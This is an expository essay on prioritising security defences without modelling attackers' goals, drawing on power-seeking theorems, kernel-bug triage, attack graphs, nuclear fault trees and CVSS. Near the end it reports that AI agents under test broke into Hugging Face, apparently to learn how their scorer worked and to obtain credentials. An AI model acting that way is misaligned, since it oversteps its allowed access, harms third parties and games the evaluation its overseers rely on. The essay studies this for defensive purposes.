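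A defender who doesn't know the attackers has a similar problem, though human attackers mostly want a few familiar things, such as money and secrets.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into a number. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For an intruder, a state could be the set of machines and accounts he controls. A goal is a function *R* that gives each state a reward. The power of a state *s* is roughly the best result an agent can achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals:

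POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over a distribution of goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent does not control where it starts, and the fraction in front rescales the total to that of a single reward.

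In one of their examples, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which raises its POWER to 2/3.

### One asset or nine

The same calculation works for attacks. Suppose a company has ten assets and two flaws. The first flaw reveals the password of an administrator who manages nine of the assets, and the second opens only the tenth, a database of research results. Nobody knows what the attackers want, so a mind-blind system models each asset's worth to an attacker as an independent, uniform draw from 0 to 1.

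If a capability reaches *k* assets, the best of them is worth less than *x* only when all *k* are, which has probability *xᵏ*. The expected worth of the best asset is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − *xᵏ*) d*x* = *k*/(*k* + 1).

This gives 0.9 for the password and 0.5 for the database flaw, so the company should deal with the password first. But if every attacker is a rival firm that wants only the research results, the password is worth nothing to them and the order reverses.

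The formula also assumes that an attacker wants only the single best asset. A criminal who locks every machine he reaches and demands a ransom for each cares about the total, which averages *k*/2.

| What attackers want | Worth of the password | Worth of the database flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The best single asset, with random values | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| As many assets as possible, with random values | 4.5 | 0.5 |
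| Only the research results | 0 | 1 |

A ranking by capability therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how attackers' goals are distributed, but the assumption doesn't have to be exactly right. Suppose a share *q* of attackers want only the research results, and the others have random goals of the first kind. The password is then worth 0.9(1 − *q*) on average and the database flaw 0.5(1 − *q*) + *q*. The database flaw ranks higher only when *q* is more than 2/7, or about 29%, which may well be the case in some industries.

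Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER "is sensitive to choice of distribution". They address this by comparing all the ways of swapping rewards between states. For example, if one attacker wants only the research results and nine others each want a different one of the remaining assets, nine of the ten prefer the password. Their theorem says that, for any starting distribution, at least as many of the swapped versions favour the agent with more options as favour the agent with fewer, provided the first agent's options include a copy of the second's with the states relabelled.

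However, the vote counts each version equally, and they note that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. Attackers are more likely to want a payroll database than a server full of test data, and the theorem can't account for this.

### When one capability includes another

Part of the ranking holds whatever attackers want. If the administrator also managed the research database, their password would open all ten assets, and no attacker could do better with the database flaw. Tarsney proves more generally that if an agent can do everything in one position that it could do in another, and more, it never expects a worse result from the first. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to choose the position with more options.

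Computer capabilities are often nested. Someone who controls the kernel can read or change any file and shut the machine down, so kernel control ranks above each of these abilities. Cryptographers rank signature forgeries on the same basis.

But Tarsney also proves that this can't be extended to a complete ranking. In his example, an agent chooses between two kinds of power over a set of possible outcomes. With ten outcomes, the choice is as follows:

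- It can rule out one outcome, and then gets one of the other nine at random.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1 in 12.

An "easy to please" agent, which is happy with every outcome but one, prefers the first kind of power because it always satisfies the agent, while the second does so 11 times in 12. A "hard to please" agent, which wants only one outcome, prefers the second kind because it gives a 1 in 4 chance of that outcome, compared with 1 in 9 for the first. So even if all outcomes are equally popular, the ranking of the two kinds of power depends on how choosy agents are.

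Attackers probably differ in this way too. A vandal who would enjoy breaking anything and fears only arrest benefits most from a flaw that lets him erase the logs. A spy who wants one blueprint benefits more from a flaw that improves his chance of finding it. A system can't rank these two flaws without information about which kind of attacker is more common.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find this attractive unless it required giving up too much or the agent was already well off. Kernel control comes close to absolute power over a single computer, though not over the network around it. The top of a capability ranking is therefore more reliable than the middle, where each flaw may allow something the others don't.

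### Worth having but not worth pursuing

Gallow raises a different objection in *Instrumental Divergence*, which is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction in Bostrom's argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one.

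An intruder who wants to copy a customer list may avoid attacking the kernel, because a failed attempt could crash the machine and alert its owner. Adding more capabilities doesn't help, because the ranking would still leave out the downsides of using them.

This objection matters most if a defender treats the ranking as a forecast. A capability ranking shows how much an attacker could do after exploiting a flaw. This assumes only that capabilities are valuable to have. Gallow accepts that this claim is plausible for some of the means on Bostrom's list, but he warns that it can become trivially true, for example if power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up.

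Gallow also tested the stronger claim mathematically, with an agent whose desires are random. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. He found only three general tendencies. Such agents lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards acts that give them more choices later.

The last tendency supports ranking by capability. In one of his examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and their values are independent draws from the same distribution, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait. Likewise, the administrator's password is worth more than the database flaw because it lets an attacker choose among nine assets after he gets in.

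But Gallow shows that a preference for more choices can differ from a preference for survival. He describes an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing may lead to further choices.

Keeping access over time is the intruder's equivalent of survival. It helps only if the attacker's goal takes time to achieve, so it is the most doubtful of the capabilities that are supposed to serve almost any goal. For example, a saboteur who wants a power station to fail tonight has no use for access next month.

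### Kernel bugs that looked harmless

Despite these objections, engineers have built tools that rank flaws by capability. A system called syzbot has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2017 and published the bugs it finds. Developers could not treat every bug as urgent. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that in June 2021 syzbot was finding a new bug at least every ten hours, while developers took 51 days on average to fix one.

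Zou and colleagues call a bug high-risk if it gives an attacker one of the following capabilities:

- writing to memory that the kernel should not write to, or writing the wrong values
- influencing which code the kernel runs next
- making the kernel release memory that it should not release, which can lead to the other two

They call every other bug low-risk, including those that only make the kernel read the wrong memory.

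The first report of a bug can make it look much less serious than it is, because the fuzzer stops as soon as it detects an error. In one case the kernel read past the end of an array, and the report described only that read. If an attacker has placed suitable data beside the array, the kernel goes on to write data and then run code at addresses the attacker chooses. Nobody seems to have noticed this, and the bug took almost four months to fix.

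SyzScope looks for such consequences automatically:

1. It fuzzes variations of the program that triggered the bug, lets the kernel continue after errors where possible, and keeps any variation that has a new effect. It does this only for bugs that developers have already fixed, because it uses the fix to check that a new effect comes from the same bug.
2. It marks the memory that an attacker might control, then traces where the kernel's code could use this data in a dangerous way.
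3. It runs the code with unknowns in place of the attacker's data and solves for values that would lead to each dangerous point. This shows whether the kernel could really get there.

Zou and colleagues ran SyzScope on 1,170 bugs with low-risk reports and found that 183 of them (16%) were high-risk. Of these, 173 allowed some kind of improper write, and 42 let an attacker influence which code ran next. The original reports were still informative, since 137 of the 287 bugs reported as stray reads were high-risk, compared with 46 of the 883 reported as warnings, failed checks or crashes.

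They don't claim that an attacker could exploit all 183 bugs, because the kernel has other defences that SyzScope doesn't try to bypass. They built working demonstrations for three of the cases that let an attacker choose which code runs. They also requested CVE entries for 32 of the bugs and had received eight when they wrote the paper. One of these led several Linux distributions to act immediately.

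SyzScope assumes that attackers can place data of their choice in certain parts of memory, but it has no information about what they want. It still relies on some human judgment, because Zou and colleagues based their definition of high risk partly on bugs that attackers had exploited.

That definition also favours some goals over others. Zou and colleagues consider a write "always more dangerous than a read", which makes sense if the attacker wants to take over the machine. But the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL allowed only reads, and those were enough to steal private keys. A stray read inside the kernel is not fully comparable, since the attacker may never see the result. A bug that reliably crashes the kernel also counts as low-risk, although a crash may be all a saboteur wants.

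### Choke points in a network

The value of a capability also depends on where the attacker has it. Running code on an isolated test machine may give an attacker no further access, while running the same code on a server that stores passwords may give access to a whole company's systems. Defenders can map this with an *attack graph*, a diagram in which each point is something an attacker might control and each arrow is a step from one point to another. A *choke point* is a point that many routes pass through.

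Suppose an attacker can get the administrator's password at the company with ten assets in three separate ways. The password gives access to every asset except the research database, which can be reached only through a flaw in the public website. There are then 27 routes through the password, three for each of nine assets, and one through the website. Fixing one of the three ways to get the password protects none of the assets, because the other two still work. Making the password useless by itself, for example by also requiring a physical key, blocks 27 of the 28 routes.

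The password scores 96% if a system counts routes and 90% if it counts assets. Discovering a fourth way to get the password would raise the first score to 97% without putting any more assets in danger, so counting assets is the better measure of possible damage. But both measures treat all ten assets alike, so they rest on the same assumption about goals as the calculation that gave 0.9 and 0.5. That assumption doesn't fit the rival firm, for which the website is the only choke point.

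A machine could draw most of such a graph from a list of flaws, network connections and permissions, but it would have more trouble with steps that involve people. For example, an attacker may get the password by telephoning the administrator and pretending to be a colleague. A mind-blind system has no basis for predicting that this would work. If people add the step themselves, the system can include it in its counts without a model of why anyone would be deceived.

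### Attacks that change a single variable

Some attacks seem to escape capability rankings because they never make a program run foreign code. In 2005, Shuo Chen and colleagues showed that attackers can get serious results by changing ordinary data in a program's memory. These are called non-control-data attacks because they don't alter the data that determines where the program jumps next. The survey *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks* reports that such attacks can do significant damage even when defences protect those jumps.

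*VIPER*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, gives an example from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The program's "authenticated" variable is 0 until the user enters a correct password. Old versions contained an error that let an attacker write any value anywhere in the program's memory. If the attacker changed this variable to 1, the program let him in, following one of its normal execution paths throughout.

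This looks difficult for a system that knows nothing about people's purposes. The variable is an ordinary whole number, and its function contains more than ten others like it. Chen and colleagues found such variables by hand and believed this required "sophisticated knowledge about program semantics", meaning knowledge of what the parts of a program are for.

Ye and colleagues noticed that most of the known attacks ended in a *system call*, a request to the operating system, such as to start a program or delete a file. Programs usually check a condition before making a sensitive call, so a variable is critical if it decides the outcome of the check. Their tool, VIPER, runs a program normally and records every point where it chooses between two paths. It then reruns the program many times, reversing one choice each time. If the program makes a sensitive call that it didn't make before, VIPER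 traces which variable controlled that choice and estimates how easily a memory error could change it. In OpenSSH, reversing the check on the variable "authenticated" makes the program open a session for the user.

VIPER tested 20 programs and found 36 such variables that an attacker could easily corrupt, 34 of them previously unknown. Most programs took less than five minutes to test. The researchers used the results to build four new attacks, which ran commands or deleted files of the attacker's choice. Einstein, a tool by Johannesmeyer, Slowinska and colleagues, searches for chains of vulnerable system calls. It found thousands of vulnerable calls in common server programs and generated 944 working attacks on one of those programs, the web server nginx.

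Chen and colleagues were therefore partly wrong. A machine can find many critical variables without knowing what they mean, by observing what else changes when they change. People still have to decide which system calls are sensitive, but they can use one list for many programs. Most of the calls on it provide general capabilities, such as running a program or changing a file's permissions.

The method misses attacks that don't lead to a new system call. Ye and colleagues leave information theft to later work. They also list 17 pieces of data that earlier attacks changed, and link 16 of them to a system call. The exception is an administrator's stored password. An attacker who changes it gains an administrator's credentials, which are useful for almost any goal.

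### How far a longer list helps

Defenders can answer some of these objections by adding capabilities to the list. They could add "can read secret data", which would cover Heartbleed, and "can stop the service", which would cover the saboteur's crash. A machine can test for both, and it could rank them below kernel control of the same computer, because kernel control includes them.

An attack that alters one record is harder to deal with, such as changing a single patient's blood type in a hospital database with a million records. The list could include the ability to change each record, but that would add a million narrow capabilities. If attackers' goals are random, each has an expected worth of 0.5, so the list would cover the attack without showing which records need the most protection. A longer list would also make Tarsney's problem worse, because most of the new capabilities don't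 include one another.

A longer list of capabilities doesn't help with fraud that uses only permitted functions. Suppose a clerk is allowed to add suppliers to a company's payment system and to approve invoices. He can invent a supplier and pay it without making any program violate its specification. He gains no new capability, and an honest clerk in the same job has the same ones.

The company can make this fraud a violation by forbidding anyone to both add a supplier and approve a payment to it. A system that doesn't model attackers' goals could then find every account that breaks the rule. But somebody has to see the danger before writing the rule, and two clerks working together can still get round it.

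## Having people supply asset values while a machine searches

A ranking by capability can't show which entries in a hospital's million patient records need the most protection, but the hospital's doctors know that a wrong blood type can kill someone and a wrong telephone number is a nuisance. If they supply this information, a machine can search for every way to alter a blood type without information about why someone would want to. Nuclear regulators, electricity companies and software security teams already divide their work roughly like this, though people still do much of the searching.

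### What passes between people and the machine

For the hospital, the work would go round in a loop:

1. People list the losses they can't accept and weight them. "A patient gets the wrong blood" might have a weight of 100, and "the appointments page is down for an hour" a weight of 1. Each loss needs a condition that the machine can check, such as a blood type in the database that differs from the laboratory's result.
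2. People state the boundary of the system. They say which computers, rooms and suppliers belong to it, and what an attacker can do at the start.
3. The machine searches for every technical path to each loss. It returns the smallest combinations of steps that would cause the loss, along with the assumptions it made about the system.
4. People read the paths, correct the machine's description of the hospital and revise the list of losses. The machine then searches again.

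In step 1, people turn their asset values into success tests with numbers attached. They don't give the machine their reasons for rating the wrong blood a hundred times worse than a broken web page, although one might still infer something about them from the numbers they chose.

Mistakes in step 2 are hard to see afterwards. If the hospital leaves out the laboratory, which an outside company runs, the machine finds no path that starts there, so its report looks reassuring.

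Step 4 gives people a chance to catch such mistakes. A nurse reading the report might point out that staff copy results by hand when the link to the laboratory fails, which creates a path the machine couldn't have found. She might also notice that one path would let someone delete allergy records, which nobody had put on the list.

### Starting from losses instead of adversaries

In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT present their security method, STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), which extends a technique for preventing accidents. A team of security specialists, operators and experts in the field first lists the losses to prevent, then works down to the conditions that could lead to them. The team concentrates more on how the system could get into a vulnerable state than on who might take advantage of it.

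The method's designers warn against considering attackers too early, though they don't claim that attackers are irrelevant. The analysis would then depend on the team's guesses about attackers' motives and abilities, which the team usually knows little about. The designers also doubt that a defence against sophisticated attackers will automatically stop simpler ones.

Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, applies the method to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The loss is damage to the centrifuges and the hazard is that they spin too fast, so the team sets the constraint that they must never exceed their maximum speed. It then looks for commands that could break this constraint, and finds that "increase speed" would do so if the centrifuges were already at the maximum. The control system might issue this command because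 of a false speed reading, whether from a broken sensor or from a saboteur. Leveson suggests adding a mechanical limiter, which would work in both cases, and concludes that intent usually doesn't matter for prevention.

A machine could do much of this work. STPA analysts ask four questions about each command: whether it is dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too briefly. A plant with 200 commands would produce 800 questions, and a machine with a good physical model of the plant could go through them all.

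However, Leveson chose the hazard after the attack, when it was widely known that Stuxnet had changed the centrifuges' speeds. An earlier version of Stuxnet instead raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, which a speed limiter would not have stopped. Leveson's starting loss, damaged centrifuges, covers both attacks. The search therefore needs to derive the hazards from the loss and the physics of the equipment, without relying on people to name them.

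The human part of the system would be harder to analyze with a machine that doesn't model people. STPA diagrams include pilots, managers and regulators as well as equipment, and many of the accidents STPA describes happen because an operator misunderstands the situation. The machine can't predict what an operator will believe when a gauge and a screen disagree. The team could give it a rule, such as "the operator follows the screen", so that it could treat the operator as another component. At the end of the analysis, STPA-Sec adds deliberate actions to the possible causes, and people also have to decide which ones to include.

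Leveson reports that hundreds of comparisons with older methods have favoured STPA. In one, several expert teams analysed the design of a nuclear safety system, and only the STPA team found the scenario that had led to a serious event at a real plant. This is encouraging, but Leveson helped develop the technique, and most of her examples are accidents rather than attacks.

### Vital areas in a nuclear plant

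Nuclear security also starts from losses but relies more on calculation. *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), makes governments responsible for deciding which radiological consequences are unacceptable. They usually set the limit as a radiation dose, or as an amount and type of radioactive material released. Analysts then check whether the plant holds enough material to exceed the limit if sabotage succeeded and no protection worked.

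If it does, they list the events a saboteur could cause. The plant's existing safety analysis is a good place to start, but it leaves out some combinations of failures because they are extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Someone with explosives could cause such a combination on purpose.

The analysts can combine the events in a *fault tree*, a diagram with the loss at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath, joined by "and" or "or". IAEA gives the example of an imaginary plant in which two accidents could cause a release:

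- The first accident causes a release if safety system 1 is out of action. This system has two lines of equipment, and either is enough. One line fails if component 1 or 2 fails, and the other if component 3 or 4 fails.
- The second accident causes a release if safety system 2 is out of action. This system works if line 3 works, or if lines 4 and 5 both work. Line 3 fails if component 5 or 6 fails, line 4 if 7 or 8 fails, and line 5 if 9 or 10 fails.

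Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the accidents and *C*₁ to *C*₁₀ the component failures. With a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or", the tree becomes

Release = *A*₁ · (*C*₁ + *C*₂) · (*C*₃ + *C*₄) + *A*₂ · (*C*₅ + *C*₆) · (*C*₇ + *C*₈ + *C*₉ + *C*₁₀).

The last bracket contains four components because system 2 fails when line 3 and either of the other two lines fail. Multiplying out gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations that include the first accident and 2 × 4 = 8 that include the second. One of these 12 combinations is *A*₁ · *C*₂ · *C*₃. All 12 are minimal, meaning that removing any event from a combination prevents the release.

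Guards protect rooms rather than single components, so the analysts next replace each event with the room where a saboteur could cause it.

| Event | Room |
|---|---|
| Disable component 1 | 1 |
| Disable component 2, 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Disable component 5 or 6 | 3 |
| Disable component 7 | 5 |
| Disable component 8, 9 or 10 | 6 |
| Cause the first accident | 8 |
| Cause the second accident | 9 |

Many of the combinations are now the same. A saboteur in room 2 can disable both lines of system 1, so he doesn't need to enter room 1. The 12 combinations of events become three combinations of rooms: 2 and 8; 3, 5 and 9; and 3, 6 and 9.

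To prevent every release, the guards have to keep saboteurs out of at least one room in each combination. They must protect either room 2 or room 8, and also either room 3, room 9, or both 5 and 6. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 possible plans, and the operator chooses one based on factors such as cost and how it would affect the running of the plant.

No step in the calculation uses an attacker model. IAEA advises analysts to list the events before considering what saboteurs can do, and then to remove any event that the expected adversary couldn't cause. If the adversary later changes, the earlier work remains valid. IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out a separate process in which governments use intelligence and other information to describe the intentions and capabilities of the adversaries a plant must withstand.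 A mind-blind system could therefore build the tree and leave the filtering to people who have read that description. Attackers' wishes can also enter earlier, because IAEA lets governments consider how attractive a plant's material is when they sort plants into categories.

### What the fault tree leaves out

All six plans prevent a release, but the plant's owner may want to prevent other losses too. Suppose she adds a forced shutdown, which happens when either safety system is out of action. A saboteur can force a shutdown without causing an accident, by entering room 2 alone, or room 3 together with room 5 or 6. Protecting rooms 8 and 9 prevents every release but does nothing to stop a shutdown. Only two of the six plans prevent both losses. One protects rooms 2 and 3, and the other protects rooms 2, 5 and 6.

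A 2012 break-in at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, caused such losses. Three peace activists cut through the fences and painted slogans on a building that stored enriched uranium. They caused no radioactive release, so an analyst using a fault tree with a release as its top event would have classed the break-in as a successful defence. But the plant suspended its nuclear operations, and the government had to explain how the activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, had got so far.

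Leveson also objects that fault trees assume accidents start with broken components. Her example is battery fires on the Boeing 787. One system was supposed to blow smoke out of the aircraft, but another shut down equipment, including the ventilation, when the battery voltage fell, so the smoke stayed inside. All the software met its specification. An analyst can add "the ventilation is off" to a fault tree, but only after noticing that this could happen without anything breaking. A machine that could simulate how the two systems affect each other might find it sooner.

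### Consequences before intent in the power grid

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It is meant to help utilities defend against sabotage through computers, and it starts by identifying their most essential processes (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). The laboratory tells companies to assume that a skilled and determined adversary will get into their networks.

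*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) goes further and assumes that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment, and can obtain any tools and expertise he needs. This lets the company set aside intent and concentrate on impact. Its leaders set a limit on the damage it can bear, such as a million dollars to repair an outage. Engineers and security staff then list events that would exceed this limit. Freeman and colleagues encourage them to include events that human error, engineering failures or natural disasters have caused before. Finally, the staff delete the events that nobody could cause through a computer.

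The company scores the remaining events on several criteria, with 0 for no impact, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. For example, it might compare malware that disconnects homes through their smart meters with malware that wrecks one large transformer.

| Criterion | Smart meters | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 5 | 3 |
| Length of outage | 3 | 5 |
| How widely the attacked equipment is used | 5 | 1 |
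| Safety | 1 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 14 | 12 |
| Total with safety counted three times | 16 | 18 |

If the company gives safety double weight, the two events tie at 15, and any heavier weight puts the transformer first. The company has to choose the weight, because the engineering facts are the same in each case.

In the later phases, the team maps the systems behind the worst events and works out what an attacker would need to know to cause them. It then tries to change the equipment so that no computer can cause the damage. The laboratory calls this a "think like the adversary" approach, but the adversary is fairly abstract, someone able and willing to cause the worst event on the list. A machine could work out what information such an attacker needs without being given a motive. Motives do play some part at the start, because Freeman and colleagues combine the owner's view of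 what is unbearable with the kinds of damage attackers might aim for.

The boundary can cause trouble here too. Companies may leave out things they don't control, such as the water supply. But Freeman and colleagues also point out that a gas-fired power station depends on a pipeline that often belongs to someone else. A company that excluded the pipeline, perhaps for good legal reasons, would be leaving out one of its own choke points.

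### Values in severity scores

Software security teams rank too many flaws to hold a workshop about each one. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score describes the flaw itself, and optional "environmental" metrics let the affected system's owner specify how much she needs its confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, a low, medium or high need multiplies the corresponding impact by 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

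Take a flaw like Heartbleed, which lets anyone on the internet read secrets but not change anything. If *w* is the multiplier for confidentiality, its score is

3.89 + 6.42 × 0.56*w*,

rounded up to one decimal place. With a medium need, this gives 7.5. For the two identical servers that hold the payroll and the invented test records, the owner could enter a high need for the first and a low one for the second. The scores would then be 9.3 and 5.7.

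However, the owner can choose from only three levels for each need, and she can't rate a blood type as more important than a telephone number in the same database. CVSS can also include information about attackers, since version 4.0 has a separate metric for whether anyone is known to be exploiting the flaw.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, analysts consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the affected software. They also judge how much the flaw could harm the organisation's mission and the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from tracking the flaw to acting on it as soon as possible.

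A machine could answer the questions about automation and control from the software alone. People have to judge the harm, and answering the question about exploitation requires a record of what attackers have done. SSVC has an advantage over a purely private valuation because it counts harm to people who don't own the system.

### Losses that nobody listed

These methods can rank only the losses that somebody has entered. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. The attackers wanted the devices' bandwidth, which they used to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. A camera's owner might have listed the loss of her privacy or the price of a new camera, but she would have had little reason to list the loss of some bandwidth. Many owners probably didn't notice that their cameras were being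 used to attack someone else.

In May 2021 criminals encrypted some of the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. They wanted money, and there is no evidence that they reached the pipeline's controls. The company itself shut down the pipeline because it feared that the malware might spread to those controls. Press reports said it also worried that it would be unable to bill its customers properly.

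Any sensible list of losses for Colonial Pipeline would have included "the fuel stops flowing". But a search could easily have missed the path to that loss, because it included a decision by the company's managers. A machine that found no technical connection between the business computers and the pumps would have reported that the fuel was safe. Idaho National Laboratory now puts Colonial Pipeline and the shipping company Maersk under the heading "Not Just OT or IT", meaning neither industrial control systems nor office computers alone.

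A year before the attack, Freeman and colleagues had advised companies to consider whether they could trust a system again after an incident. A company could turn this advice into a rule for the machine, such as "if we can't show that the controls are clean, we stop the pipeline". The machine could then find how an attack on the business computers could stop the fuel, without modelling how managers make decisions.

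In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that some agents also wanted credentials, shared infrastructure or solutions to particular tasks.

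The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built such a check. So some of what the agents hoped to learn about may not have existed, and Hugging Face could hardly have listed it as an asset. The company could have listed "files we hold for other people", which would cover most things an intruder might look for on its servers. But such a broad entry doesn't help decide which files to protect first.

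An attacker model might not have done better, because a model of thieves, spies and saboteurs would probably have missed these intruders too. To anticipate them, someone would have had to know that the agents were taking a test and what they believed about its scoring, and OpenAI was much better placed to know this than Hugging Face.

### Adding generic resources to the list

An owner can guard against some omissions by giving every device a minimum value for the resources that almost any attacker could use, such as bandwidth, computing power, position in a network and identity (the passwords and keys that let someone act as another user).

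Such a list would have included a camera's bandwidth, which is what Mirai's operators wanted. But people might have given it a very low value, because criminals pay very little for a compromised computer, as Herley's figures show, and a camera's owner has little to lose from sharing her connection. The danger becomes clear only when someone adds the devices together. If 100,000 cameras can each send one megabit per second, an attacker who controls them all can send 100 gigabits per second. A search run for the manufacturer could cover all of the cameras, rather than the single one in a household, so the manufacturer or a regulator would be better placed than the owner to supply the value.

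The list would have helped only partly with Colonial Pipeline. An analyst who considered position in the network would have examined the links between the business computers and the controls, but would not have learned from this that the company might stop pumping fuel as a precaution, or that billing mattered so much.

The list would also have covered the credentials and infrastructure that some of the agents wanted from Hugging Face, but not their main aim of learning about the scorer. It might still have been enough, because the agents had to get into the company's systems before they could learn anything there. Protecting identity and position would have made the attack harder whatever they hoped to find.

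### Signs of an incomplete list

A machine can find some of the gaps by comparing its results with the list. One sign of a gap is a device that gives an attacker a lot of capability but doesn't lead to any listed loss. The cameras infected by Mirai would fit, because an intruder could run his own code on them and their owners would have lost almost nothing. The machine can't determine whether the value should be zero, but it can prompt a person to check.

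Another way to check a list of losses is to look for parts of the system that no listed loss depends on. Each server presumably does something useful, so if permanently losing the billing computers would cause none of the losses on a pipeline company's list, the list may be incomplete. Freeman and colleagues include the timely collection of accurate volume data among the functions that a gas company should consider, and a company needs such data to send its bills.

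People can also check whether each past outage, complaint and insurance claim matches a loss on the list. A nuclear plant that had listed only radioactive releases would find no entry for an incident like the one at Y-12.

To estimate how many losses are missing, an organisation can ask two groups to make separate lists. Suppose the engineers list 20 losses and the finance department lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The finance department found half of the engineers' losses. If its 15 losses are also half of all losses, there should be 30 altogether. The two lists contain 25 different losses, so about five are probably missing.

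This estimate assumes that the groups think independently. Colleagues tend to remember the same disasters and overlook the same dangers, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. A hospital could reduce the problem by asking nurses, patients and suppliers as well as its security staff.

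## Allocating protection without knowing the attacker's goals

A hospital that has put a value on every loss it can think of still has to divide a limited number of guards or engineers' hours among assets of different value, usually without knowing which of them an intruder will target. *Worst-case allocation* spreads protection so that the largest expected loss from any attack is as small as possible. It requires the defender's asset values and a threat model of what attackers can do, but not knowledge of what they want.

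Suppose a successful attack on asset *i* causes the defender a loss of *Lᵢ*, and a guard who would stop the attack is present a fraction *cᵢ* of the time. The expected loss from an attack on that asset is (1 − *cᵢ*)*Lᵢ*. The defender chooses the fractions to minimize the largest expected loss across all assets.

### One guard and three assets

A company has three assets, and losing them would cost it 10, 6 and 3 million dollars. Its one guard can watch one asset at a time. Each morning the company picks the guard's post at random. Attackers may know the odds but not where the guard is that day.

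If one attack were worse than all the others, the company could lower the maximum by moving a little of the guard's time to that asset. The worst attacks should therefore be equally bad. Trying this with the first two assets gives

10(1 − *c*₁) = 6(1 − *c*₂) and *c*₁ + *c*₂ = 1,

so *c*₁ is 62.5%, *c*₂ is 37.5%, and an attack on either asset costs 3.75 on average. The third asset costs only 3 even with no guard, so any time spent there would be wasted. The table compares this plan with three simpler ones.

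| Where the guard spends the time | Attack on asset 1 | Attack on asset 2 | Attack on asset 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at asset 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| A third of the time at each | 6.67 | 4 | 2 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to the losses | 4.74 | 4.11 | 2.53 | 4.74 |
| 62.5%, 37.5% and 0% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 3.75 |

No other plan can have a lower cap. With no guard, an attacker who picks the first asset three times in eight and the second five times in eight would cause an average loss of 7.5. A guard at the first asset saves 10 × 3/8 = 3.75, a guard at the second saves 6 × 5/8 = 3.75, and a guard at the third saves nothing. So this attacker causes an average loss of at least 3.75 however the company assigns the guard.

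A computer can solve much larger problems of this kind. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to allocate several types of protection across many sites when each type works better at some sites than at others.

### Wrong goals and wrong values

Suppose the attacker wants only the third asset. He finds it unguarded and causes a loss of 3, which is still under the cap. A company that had known his goal would have kept the guard there and lost nothing, so not knowing it added 3 to the loss. If he wanted only the first asset, not knowing his goal would add 3.75, which is the most it can ever add.

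The cap on losses covers every choice an attacker could make, so it holds even if the attacker is greedy, irrational or mistaken about what they are stealing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly looking for a scoring check that may not have existed. A cap on Hugging Face's losses would have held even if nobody had guessed that.

The cap holds even if the company is wrong about attackers' goals, but it can fail if the asset values are wrong. Suppose the third asset is actually worth 20, perhaps because someone has copied the payroll into what the company thinks is a test database. The guard never visits it, so an attack on it causes a loss of 20, more than five times the supposed cap. With the correct values, the guard would have spent a third of the time at the first asset and two-thirds at the third, capping the loss at 6.67.

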